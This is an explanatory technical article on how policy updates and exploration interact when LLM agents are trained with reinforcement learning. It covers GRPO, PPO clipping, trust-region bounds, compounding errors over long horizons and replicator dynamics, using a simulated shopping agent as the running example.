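# How policy updates and exploration shape each other in long-horizon agent training

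## The training loop in which an agent produces its own data

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule rates what it did, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models have applied this method mostly to single answers, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. More recently, they have applied it to agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, calling tools or clicking through pages and reading the results.

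The agent produces its own training data. Each policy update changes how the agent acts, and the next update uses the resulting attempts. The longer the task, the more steps a small change early in an attempt can affect. This loop can cause failures that don't occur when a model learns from a fixed set of examples.

### A shopping agent

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real Amazon products and 12,087 written instructions telling an agent what to buy. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used the site to train two of Alibaba's small open Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) still used nearly the same set-up.

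Feng and colleagues print a full five-turn attempt at one shopping task, in which the agent had to buy a men's tuxedo shirt for gym workouts, in the colour "b-blue", size xx-large, for under 40 dollars. The agent searched and got a page of ten products. It wrote in its reasoning that the first, a T-shirt with 3D graphics, was close to the request but not exact, and clicked it. It then chose blue and xx-large and clicked "Buy Now".

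Those five turns illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. A **state** is the situation in which the agent has to decide, which here consists of the instruction, the current page and the two most recent steps. Strictly, this is only an observation, because the site also keeps a hidden list of each product's attributes, which it uses for scoring. An **action** is the text the model writes in reply, made up of some reasoning followed by a search query or the name of a button. The **policy** is the model with its current weights, which gives every possible action a probability in every state; π(a | s; θ) is the probability of action a in state s when the weights are θ. A **trajectory**, or rollout, is the whole attempt, from the first search to the purchase.

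The **horizon** is the number of decisions in a trajectory, and it depends on what counts as a decision. Feng and colleagues allow up to 15 turns, each with up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). If each turn counts as a decision, the horizon is at most 15. Because a language model picks its text one token at a time, each token can also count as a decision, which raises the maximum to 7,680.

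At the end of the task, the original site gives a **reward** between 0 and 1. Suppose the instruction asks for black-and-blue waterproof sneakers with soft soles for under 90 dollars. The product must match two attributes, one option and one price limit, so an affordable waterproof pair in the right colour but with hard soles gets 3/4. A further factor lowers the score if the product is of the wrong type altogether. Feng and colleagues use a coarser rule for training: 10 for a complete success, 0 for anything else, and a penalty of 0.1 for an invalid action. Under that rule, the hard-soled sneakers earn 0, the same as a completely unrelated product.

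### From attempts to advantages

A training iteration starts with 16 instructions. The agent attempts each one eight times, which gives 128 trajectories. The site is deterministic, so the same click on the same page always leads to the same next page. The eight attempts at an instruction therefore differ only because the model samples its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. If it always chose the most likely token, all eight attempts would be identical and there would be nothing to compare.

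**Exploration** is the sampling of actions or trajectories other than those the policy currently favours, such as opening the fourth product on a page when the model nearly always opens the first. The amount of exploration depends largely on how spread out the policy's probabilities are, which **policy entropy** measures. For options with probabilities p, entropy is −Σ p log p. An agent that picks between "x-large" and "xx-large" with even odds has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). At odds of 90 to 10 the entropy is 0.33, and at complete certainty it is zero. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use entropy to gauge exploration in *RAGEN*, a system for training agents over many turns. The gauge is rough, because a model that phrases its reasoning in many different ways can have high token entropy even if it clicks the same button every time.

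Next the algorithm has to turn rewards into a signal for learning. A raw reward of 10 is hard to interpret by itself, since the task may have been trivial. The useful quantity is the **advantage**: how much better an attempt did than the policy's average from the same starting point. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict that average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, drops the critic and takes the average from the group of attempts itself:

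Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In an invented example, a group of four attempts at the tuxedo shirt has a mean reward of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 5.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a matching shirt | 10 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Buys the wrong size | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Buys the wrong colour | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
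| Runs out of turns | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The advantages always sum to zero, but their size depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. The table uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three. Dividing by four instead would give advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. *OR Else* (2026), a paper proposing a different policy loss, lists this convention among the things that affect how informative the estimate is, along with group size and the variety of rewards. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are the same. Feng and colleagues try leaving out the division by the standard deviation, because it inflates the signal from groups whose rewards hardly vary.

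The advantage is relative to the current policy. If two of the four attempts had succeeded, the same purchase would have had an advantage of 0.87, and if three had, 0.5. A trajectory's value for training therefore changes as the agent that produced it changes.

The signal is also coarse, because plain GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. In a successful attempt, a clumsy search query gets as much credit as the correct choice of size. When several attempts pass through the same page, Feng and colleagues' method also compares the actions taken there by the rewards that followed, discounting later ones. If an agent opens the wrong product, backs out and then opens the right one, opening the right product gets more credit than opening the wrong one.

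### From advantages to new weights

The update raises the probability of trajectories with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) expresses the core of this update as maximising Σ Aᵢ log p(τᵢ; θ), where Aᵢ is the advantage of trajectory i and p(τᵢ; θ) is its probability under the current weights. In the example, the optimiser makes every token of the successful attempt somewhat more likely and every token of the other three somewhat less likely.

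Two devices restrain how far an update moves the policy on the evidence of one batch. The first uses the **importance ratio**, which is the probability of an action under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. This ratio equals 1 before the update begins. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which clips the ratio to a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, so that the objective offers no further gain for moving the ratio past the edge of the band. The clipping applies only to gains, so a change that makes the objective worse still counts in full. GRPO uses the same clipping.

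The other device is a penalty on **KL divergence**, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. GRPO penalizes the policy for diverging from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If the reference model gives "x-large" and "xx-large" a probability of 0.5 each and the trained policy gives "xx-large" a probability of 0.9, the divergence at that decision is 0.37. Feng and colleagues multiply the divergence by 0.01 before subtracting it from the objective, so the penalty is a fairly weak constraint.

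After the update, the agent returns to the shop with new weights and another 16 instructions. Feng and colleagues repeat this loop 150 times, and Zhang and colleagues repeat it 250 times.

Trajectories are **on-policy** if they come from the policy being updated and **off-policy** if they come from any other source. Yao and colleagues recorded more than 1,600 attempts by human shoppers, which are off-policy for any model. An agent's own attempts also start to become off-policy as soon as its weights change. Feng and colleagues feed each iteration's data to the optimiser in mini-batches of 64, so by the second mini-batch the policy already differs slightly from the one that produced the data. Many systems save time by training on older data, which makes this gap much wider.

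### The weights inside the sampling distribution

What the loop tries to maximise takes one line. As Wang and colleagues write it for agents, it is the expected reward over trajectories that the policy itself generates:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from p(τ; θ)

For the five-turn purchase, the probability p(τ; θ) is the product of the opening page's probability, the policy's probability for each of the five actions, and the site's probability of returning each next page. The weights θ appear only in the policy's factors. The reward R(τ) does not depend on θ, because training does not change the score for buying a blue T-shirt. Training can therefore raise J only by shifting probability from some trajectories to others, which changes the distribution from which the data come.

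The gradient has the same structure. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimisation from its online course, derives it in a few steps:

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)]

The website's response probabilities do not depend on θ, so their terms drop out of the gradient. Running the current policy and recording what happens gives an estimate of the remaining average. Advantages subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward from that starting point, to make the estimate less noisy without changing the expected gradient.

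In supervised learning, by contrast, a model learns from a fixed dataset of inputs x and correct outputs y by minimising the average of −log π(y | x; θ). Updating the weights θ changes the loss but not the dataset. Suppose a poor update leaves a shopping agent clicking "Buy Now" as soon as a product page opens, without choosing a size. If the agent is learning from the human demonstrations, its next batch still shows people choosing sizes. The loss on those examples is high, and the gradient makes the agent more likely to choose a size again. If the agent is learning from its own attempts, the updated policy generates the next 128 trajectories. If none of them includes choosing a size, nothing in the batch can show that choosing one would have helped.

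*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) compares supervised and reinforcement learning in a toy problem with a single decision. Let u be the probability that the policy picks the right action. The strength of the supervised gradient is proportional to 1 − u, and that of the reinforcement-learning gradient to u(1 − u). The extra factor u appears because the agent gets the reward only when it picks the right action, which happens with probability u. At u = 0.01, these expressions equal 0.99 and 0.0099, so the reinforcement-learning gradient is a hundred times weaker when the agent still has nearly everything to learn.

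OpenAI warns that a policy-gradient program can reduce its loss on a given batch while the agent's performance collapses, and advises watching the average reward. This can happen because the loss matches the true objective only in its gradient, and only at the weights used to collect the data. A falling loss is therefore a less reliable sign of progress than it normally is in supervised learning.

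### Three links, and two kinds of feedback

The loop has three steps. First, the policy's weights determine which attempts the agent makes, and therefore its **state distribution**, which is how often it reaches each situation when acting for itself. For example, a shopping agent that always buys from the first page of results never sees the second page. Second, rewards and group comparisons turn the attempts into advantages. Third, the optimiser uses the advantages to update the weights, within the limits set by clipping and the KL penalty. A change in any step passes through the other two and returns to where it started. This feedback is self-correcting if it weakens the change and self-reinforcing if it strengthens it.

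The same habit can be subject to either, depending on how common it already is. Suppose that the agent clicks "Buy Now" too early with probability q, and that this lowers its chance of success by r. Flawed attempts fall short of the group's average by only r(1 − q), because that average includes them and is already lowered by qr. Since they make up a fraction q of all attempts, the total push against the flaw is r·q(1 − q). *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. With r = 0.2, the push is 0.018 when the flaw appears in a tenth of attempts, 0.05 when it appears in half, and 0.018 again when it appears in nine tenths. It strengthens until the flaw appears in half of attempts, then weakens because fewer flawless attempts remain for comparison.

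Fading resistance does harm only when something pushes the flaw upward, and Liu and colleagues argue that something usually does. Successive prompts in an agent's task are nearly identical, and one set of weights handles them all, so an update that rewards "Buy Now" on a page where the size is already chosen also makes that action more likely on a page where it is not. They treat this spillover as a constant push c. With c = 0.03 in the example, this push and the resistance balance at q ≈ 0.18 and q ≈ 0.82. A flaw that starts below 0.82 settles at 0.18, while one that starts above 0.82 takes over.

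Liu and colleagues put the border of their "danger zone" at one half. With these numbers, resistance only begins to weaken there. The tipping point depends on c, and if c exceeds 0.05 there is no safe region. The constant push is, as they acknowledge, a simplification, because the push shrinks once the good actions that cause it are nearly certain and earn little further advantage. Still, the model makes it plausible that two runs with the same rewards and algorithm could end in different places because they started with different habits.

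Good strategies also spread through self-reinforcing feedback. An agent that begins to write precise search queries reaches better results pages and succeeds more often there, so it collects more successful examples of what to do on such pages. When a bad habit reinforces itself, training can collapse. A run may also settle into neither pattern. Li and colleagues describe a self-perpetuating cycle in which the policy's entropy repeatedly surges and subsides.

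## How a small change in the policy becomes a large change in trajectories

For a task of any length, the probability of a trajectory is the same kind of product as for the five-turn purchase:

p(τ; θ) = p(s₁) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here p(s₁) is the probability of the first state, and P is the environment's probability of each next state. An update can change all of the policy's factors at once, and the changes multiply.

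Suppose a task takes 50 steps, every step has to be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.98. It completes the task 36% of the time, because 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. An update that raises the per-step probability to 0.99 raises completion to 61%, and one that lowers it to 0.97 lowers completion to 22%. On a five-step task, going from 0.98 to 0.99 would only raise completion from 90% to 95%.

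The same multiplication affects which trajectories the agent samples. A trajectory's probability under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one, equals the product of the importance ratios at each decision, because the environment's factors cancel. If the importance ratio is 1.02 at every decision, well inside PPO's usual clipping band of 0.8 to 1.2, a trajectory of 50 decisions becomes 2.7 times as likely, and one of 1,000 decisions becomes about 400 million times as likely.

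In practice some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they cancel only partly. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the ratios while training a language model with GRPO in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*. The ratio for single tokens stayed fairly steady from the start of a response to its end, but the ratio for all the preceding text drifted further from 1 at later positions. For a language model that text is the state, so the drift is a change in the state distribution. Their method adds a correction for it.

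### Why the gradient has no term for the changing states

The weights affect expected reward through what the agent does in each state and how often it reaches that state. The gradient would seem to need a derivative for each effect. The second would be very hard to compute because it depends on how the environment responds.

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the second derivative is unnecessary. Their policy gradient theorem, on which PPO and GRPO still rest, is:

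∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s; θ) · Q(s, a)

In this formula, d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the current policy. Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the current policy. The formula does not include the derivative of d.

The proof starts from V(s), the expected reward from state s, which is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions. Its derivative is the change in the action probabilities at s, weighted by Q, plus the change in expected reward from the next state. The second term can be expanded in the same way. Repeating this expansion gives a sum of the first term over all states, with each state weighted by how often the current policy visits it.

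The formula therefore already accounts for an action's consequences for later states through Q. If opening the first product usually leads a shopping agent to a dead end, Q for that click is low. The gradient leaves out the interaction between changes, where the agent acts differently early on and then also acts differently in the states this leads to. If each change has size δ, their interaction has size δ², which becomes negligible as δ shrinks to zero.

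Real updates have finite size, so the gradient only approximates their effect. In the 50-step task, the derivative of q⁵⁰ at q = 0.98 is 18.6. The gradient therefore predicts that a per-step improvement of 0.01 will add 18.6 percentage points to the completion rate, but the actual gain is 24.1 points. For a per-step decline of 0.01, it predicts a loss of 18.6 points, but the actual loss is 14.6. Most of the discrepancy comes from the δ² terms for the 1,225 pairs of steps, which together contribute 4.6 points.

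### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what researchers now call the performance difference lemma. It gives an exact expression for the difference in performance between an old policy π and any new policy π′, however different the two policies are.

The derivation is short for a task with a single reward at the end. Let the new policy run, and at every state write down V(s), the reward that the old policy would get on average from there. At the start, this number averages J(π), the old policy's expected reward. At the end nothing remains to be decided, so the number is simply the reward, which averages J(π′). The difference between the two is the sum of the changes along the way. After action aₜ, the next state's V averages Q(sₜ, aₜ), so the average change at that step is Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ). This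 is the advantage A(sₜ, aₜ) of a single action under the old policy, and adding up the steps gives:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ)], with states and actions from π′

Kakade and Langford state it for tasks without a fixed end, where a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A factor of 1/(1 − γ) replaces the horizon.

In the 50-step task, suppose the old policy acts correctly with probability 0.98 at each step and the new one with probability 0.99. The new policy reaches step t without a mistake with probability 0.99ᵗ⁻¹. At that step, it is 0.01 more likely than the old policy to act correctly. After a correct action, the old policy would complete the remaining steps without a mistake with probability 0.98⁵⁰⁻ᵗ. The product of these three numbers is step t's contribution to the difference in success rate. The contributions rise from 0.0037 at the first step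 to 0.0061 at the last, and they sum to exactly the 24.1-point difference.

The difficulty is that the lemma needs states from the new policy, while the training data come from the old one. Algorithms therefore use the old policy's states instead, which gives a surrogate objective:

L(π′) = E[Σₜ (π′(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)) · A(sₜ, aₜ)], with states and actions from π

The importance ratio in L corrects for the change in actions, but L does not correct for the change in states. In the example, every step now contributes 0.0037, for a total of 18.6 points. This equals the change predicted from the gradient because L matches the true difference in both value and slope at the old policy. PPO and GRPO optimise clipped versions of this surrogate, using estimated advantages.

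### An error that grows with the square of the horizon

How far off the surrogate can be depends on how much the policy changes in a single state. This change is usually measured by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new action probabilities. If the probability of "xx-large" goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and that of "x-large" from 0.5 to 0.1, the total variation is 0.4. Let ε be the largest total variation between the old and new policies in any state.

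*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the classical argument for a language model with a terminal reward between 0 and 1. Under the old policy, the advantages in any state average zero, because they measure actions against the policy's own average. Each advantage also lies between -1 and 1. If the new policy moves at most ε of probability from some actions to others, its expected advantage in any state is therefore at most 2ε in size.

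Next come the states. Both policies start from the same distribution, and each step adds at most ε to the total variation between their state distributions, so by step t it is at most (t − 1)ε. Swapping one distribution for the other changes the average of any quantity by at most twice the quantity's largest size times the total variation. At step t the error is therefore at most 2 · 2ε · (t − 1)ε. Over T steps this adds up to:

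|J(π′) − J(π) − L(π′)| ≤ 2T(T − 1)ε²

One factor of ε comes from the changed actions and the other from the changed states. The horizon T also enters twice, because an error can occur at each of the T steps and because the state distributions have more time to diverge.

For the 50-step task with ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.49, while the actual error is 0.055. A bound above 1 is useless because the reward only runs from 0 to 1. The table gives the largest ε that keeps the bound at or below 1.

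| Number of decisions | Largest ε |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 0.014 |
| 4,096 | 0.00017 |
| 7,680 | 0.00009 |

The first row shows the shopping agent's maximum horizon in turns, and the last row shows it in tokens. The probability of a turn's text is a product over as many as 512 tokens, so the change per turn can be hundreds of times the change per token. Counting in turns therefore gives a shorter horizon but doesn't make the policy update any safer.

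Li and colleagues consider a response of 4,096 tokens in which the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 at every token. The classical bound on the error is 1,677. They then derive tighter bounds, partly from the fact that KL divergences add up along a trajectory, so total variation grows at most with the square root of the number of steps. This lowers the bound to 35. Further assumptions about the divergence between whole trajectories lower it to 8.2, or to 4.1 in the most favourable case.

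They describe the resulting guarantees as non-vacuous, but 4.1 still exceeds the reward's full range. The most favourable case also assumes a total variation of 0.05 between whole trajectories, which alone limits the change in expected reward to 0.05. At these lengths, the bounds are more useful for explaining why long tasks are sensitive to small policy changes than for certifying that a particular update is safe.

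They are also worst cases. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the error exactly, as an average over the old policy's responses. With ρₜ for the importance ratio at token t, the amount by which the surrogate overstates the improvement is:

Δ = E[R · Σₜ (ρₜ − 1)(1 − Πⱼ﹥ₜ ρⱼ)]

Each term multiplies a change at one token by the combined change at all later tokens, so Δ is zero if an update changes the policy at only one position, however large the change. Terms with opposite signs can also cancel. The error approaches the worst case only if changes throughout the response reinforce each other.

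### Limiting the step

The predicted gain grows in proportion to the size of the step, while the possible error grows with its square, so a small enough step in a promising direction must help. Kakade and Langford used this to build an algorithm called conservative policy iteration. It finds a candidate policy that favours actions with high advantages, then follows the candidate with a small probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. Until the agent takes its first action from the candidate, its states are distributed as they would be under the old policy, so the old data still describe them. The probability that the agent has taken no action from the candidate after t steps is (1 − α)ᵗ.

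They prove that a suitable α guarantees an improvement whenever the candidate has a positive average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, but the guaranteed progress is slow. With γ = 0.99 (a horizon of about 100 steps), rewards between 0 and 1, and an average advantage of 0.1, their formula gives α = 0.00025. The agent then takes one action in 4,000 from the candidate, and the guaranteed gain in average reward per step is 0.00125.

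Mixing policies is also awkward with neural networks, because after many updates the policy is a mixture of many networks. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration still has no version for approximate value functions that keeps its guarantee at every step.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, did away with the mixtures. Their algorithm, TRPO, rests on a bound that holds for any two policies that give probabilities to actions:

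J(π′) ≥ J(π) + L(π′) − C · (largest KL divergence in any state)

The constant C is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every iteration never makes the policy worse, provided it knows the advantages exactly. But when γ = 0.99 and the largest advantage is 1, C is 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.0001 in a single state is enough to lower the right-hand side by almost 4.

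Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty would make the steps very small. TRPO instead sets a fixed limit on the KL divergence, the "trust region", and maximises the surrogate within it. Enforcing the limit in every state would be impractical, so the algorithm applies it to the average over the states in the data. TRPO learned simulated swimming, hopping and walking, and played Atari games from screen images, mostly with steady improvement. These results were good evidence for the approach, but the theorem no longer guaranteed the improvement. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later gave a worst-case guarantee for the average-KL version.

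Language-model training has kept TRPO's reasoning more than its algorithm, which needs second-order information and scales poorly. PPO and GRPO use clipping instead, which takes less computation but restrains the policy less than it seems to. Clipping removes the incentive to move further once the probability ratio leaves a set range, but it does not pull the policy back. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that clipping defines no formal trust region and that a policy can step arbitrarily far outside the range.

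Qi and colleagues add that the importance ratio of one sampled token is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. If a rare token goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and clipping applies, even though less than one percentage point of probability has moved. If a dominant token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual clipping range, even though 19 percentage points have moved to other tokens. The second change has a much larger effect on the states where later steps begin. They therefore replace the ratio test with an estimate of the divergence between the old and new policies, and they report more stable training than with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

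The 2015 bound is still the starting point for new methods. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) replaces the hard cut-off with a smooth penalty based on divergence. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it as a framework for describing current algorithms. All three measure divergence from the policy that produced the data. GRPO's KL penalty instead measures divergence from a fixed reference model, so it restrains total drift over a run but does not specifically limit any single update.

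### Imitation and recovery from mistakes

The same compounding appears when an agent learns by copying an expert. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) observed that an imitator violates supervised learning's assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution, because its actions influence which states it faces next. They showed that errors compound, with a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the horizon.

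The bound on an imitator's errors grows with the square of the horizon because one error can spoil every later step. Suppose the imitator errs with probability 0.02 at each step in states familiar from the demonstrations, and that one error takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets every later step wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then at most 0.02 · T(T + 1)/2. For 50 steps, the bound is 25.5 and the exact expected number is 18.8. For 100 steps, the exact number is 57.5, about three times as many for twice the horizon.

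Recovery removes one of the two factors of T. If the agent always gets back to familiar territory within three steps, each error spoils at most three steps, and the expected total is at most 3 for a 50-step task and 6 for a 100-step one. The growth is now linear. (These figures count a cost at every step. With a single reward at the end, the loss can't exceed that reward, and the compounding shows up as a higher chance of failure.)

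Recovery also makes the outcome less sensitive to changes in the policy. In the earlier 50-step task, the agent gets each step right with probability 0.98 and completes the task 36% of the time. If it also notices and undoes nine out of ten mistakes, it completes the task 90% of the time, ignoring the extra steps this takes. Changing the per-step probability to 0.99 or 0.97 then gives 95% or 86%, compared with 61% or 22% without recovery. A 50-step task with reversible mistakes can therefore be much more forgiving than a shorter one with irreversible mistakes, such as a mistaken purchase that ends the episode.

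Competent experts rarely get into trouble, so their demonstrations rarely show how to recover from it. Ross and Bagnell addressed this by gradually handing over control from the expert's policy to the learner's across several rounds of training. They tested the method on Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, and on Mario Bros. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a later algorithm from the same line of work to software agents, whose early mistakes can cause a whole attempt to fail.

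An agent trained by reinforcement learning reaches the states that follow its own mistakes without anyone arranging it. It still has to recover from them at least occasionally, because otherwise all the attempts from that point get the same score and there is nothing to reinforce.

### When retraining settles down

Limits on the step apply to one update at a time, so they don't guarantee that the whole loop eventually settles. The clearest conditions for that come from outside reinforcement learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and the bank then retrains on the results.

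In the simplest version, the bank fits the best possible model to the data that the last model produced, deploys it, collects new data and repeats. A model is *performatively stable* if it is already the best fit to the data that it produces itself, in which case retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1

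Sensitivity is how far the data distribution can move for a given change in the weights. Smoothness is the maximum rate at which the gradient of the loss changes as the weights or the data change. Curvature is the minimum rate at which the loss curves upward in any direction, and it must be positive everywhere (strong convexity). Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most sensitivity times smoothness divided by curvature, so if that quantity is below 1, repeated retraining makes all starting models converge to the same model.

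One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With illustrative numbers, suppose the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining moves θ to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and it converges to 0.25. At that point the predicted probability equals the true one, but average squared error is lowest at θ of about 0.33, because a more extreme prediction makes the coin more predictable.

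Convergence therefore doesn't prove that a model is good, and the gap between the stable model and the best one can be much larger than in this example. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model is the worst possible one.

Retraining can also fail to settle. Suppose the outcome is always 0 when the prediction is at least one half and always 1 when the prediction is lower. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps in the outcome are common in practice, because people often act on whether a prediction passes a threshold.

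Neural policies do not meet the conditions. Strong convexity would imply a single best set of weights, but swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, gives different weights and an identical policy. Sensitivity can also grow with the horizon, as the same change in the weights shifts the data further. If the agent always takes its most likely action, a tiny change in the weights can flip one choice and replace the rest of the trajectory, much like the threshold in the alternating example. Deep networks also generally have no single smoothness limit that holds for all possible weights. Training may still converge, but this theorem does not guarantee it, because, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses, every assumption must hold.

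The analogy between repeated retraining and reinforcement learning is also imperfect. Repeated retraining treats the latest data as fixed, even though the next model will change them. The policy gradient, measured on fresh data, accounts for the effect of actions on what follows. Sutton and colleagues proved that a version of policy iteration based on this gradient converges to a point where the gradient is zero, given suitable value estimates, bounded rewards and step sizes that shrink at the right rate. An algorithm that fully optimised the surrogate on every batch would be closer to repeated retraining, and clipping and trust regions are partly meant to prevent such full optimisation.

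A nearly zero gradient can mean that the agent rarely visits the states where it still needs to improve. Kakade and Langford give an example with two states, i and j, in which the agent initially spends 80% of its time in i and 20% in j. It learns to stay in i, where it gets most of its experience. That reduces its visits to j, which slows its learning there, and average reward stops improving for a very long time. The share of time in j falls as low as one part in ten million, so the agent gets almost no experience from which to learn how its behaviour there should change.

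## Why sampled strategies grow and rare ones are lost

In Kakade and Langford's example, the agent stops learning about a state because it rarely visits it. An agent can lose a whole strategy in the same way. Suppose a shopping agent handles instructions in three ways. In 90% of attempts, it buys the first product that looks close and earns an average reward of 0.5. In 9%, it compares several products from the first page of results and earns an average of 0.6. In the remaining 1%, it rewrites its query, checks every option before buying and earns an average of 1.0. Its average reward across all attempts is then 0.514.

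Training should move the agent towards careful searching. Whether it does, and how fast, depends on how the optimiser turns advantages into probabilities and how often careful searching appears in the data.

### Growth in proportion to advantage

The simplest model gives each strategy i its own adjustable number, a logit θᵢ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

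Write θ̇ᵢ for the rate at which a logit changes during training, and ṗᵢ for the rate at which the probability changes. Differentiating the softmax gives:

ṗᵢ / pᵢ = θ̇ᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ θ̇ⱼ

The left side is the strategy's relative growth rate. A strategy gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the average rate across all strategies, weighted by their probabilities.

The expected reward is J = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ, and its derivative with respect to θᵢ is pᵢ(rᵢ − J), or pᵢAᵢ. An optimiser can use this gradient directly or convert it into the **natural gradient**, which is the direction that raises reward most for a given small KL divergence between the old and new policies. The conversion multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much divergence a small change in the weights causes. For a softmax policy, multiplying this matrix by the list of rewards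 gives exactly the entries pᵢ(rᵢ − J). The natural gradient is therefore just the list of rewards, so θ̇ᵢ = rᵢ, and substituting this into the growth formula gives:

ṗᵢ / pᵢ = rᵢ − J = Aᵢ

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, which describes how each type's share of a population grows according to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Here the types are strategies, and each one's share grows in proportion to its advantage, however rare it is.

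With the plain gradient, θ̇ᵢ = pᵢAᵢ, and the growth rate becomes:

ṗᵢ / pᵢ = pᵢAᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ²Aⱼ

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill et al., 2019) compares the two equations and attributes the slow recovery of rare actions to the extra factor pᵢ. In the shopping example, this factor reverses the order of the two better strategies.

| Strategy | Probability | Reward | Growth rate, natural gradient | Growth rate, plain gradient |
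|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick buying | 0.90 | 0.5 | −0.014 | −0.002 |
| Comparing | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.086 | 0.018 |
| Careful searching | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.486 | 0.015 |

Careful searching is the best strategy, with nearly six times the advantage of comparing, but it is only a ninth as probable. Under the plain gradient, comparing therefore grows faster than careful searching, even though it is a mediocre strategy.

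With exact gradients, both equations eventually bring careful searching close to 100%. Under the natural gradient, comparing never exceeds 13%, and careful searching passes 50% after about 9 units of time. Under the plain gradient, comparing first climbs to about 65%, and careful searching takes about 113 units to pass 50%.

Hennes and colleagues show the same slowness in matching pennies, a game in which a player wins by making the same choice as the opponent. Their opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. A plain-gradient player learns heads, and by the time the opponent switches, tails has become so rare that its logit rises slowly. Noise does not cause the delay, because the player sees the payoff of every action in every round. They fix this with a one-line change that skips the gradient through the softmax, which removes the extra factor.

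The extra factor also affects equally good strategies. Under the replicator equation, the ratio p₁/p₂ between the probabilities of two strategies with the same positive advantage A stays constant. Under the plain gradient, the logarithm of that ratio grows at the rate A(p₁ − p₂), so the more common strategy pulls further ahead only because it started ahead. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any number of equally good best strategies.

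### Groups that miss the best strategy

Both equations use every strategy's true average reward, but GRPO has only the rewards from a group of attempts. The probability that a group of 16 contains no careful search is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. When that happens, the careful strategy's reward of 1.0 has no effect on the update. An agent would need 299 attempts at the same instruction for a 95% chance of using the strategy at least once.

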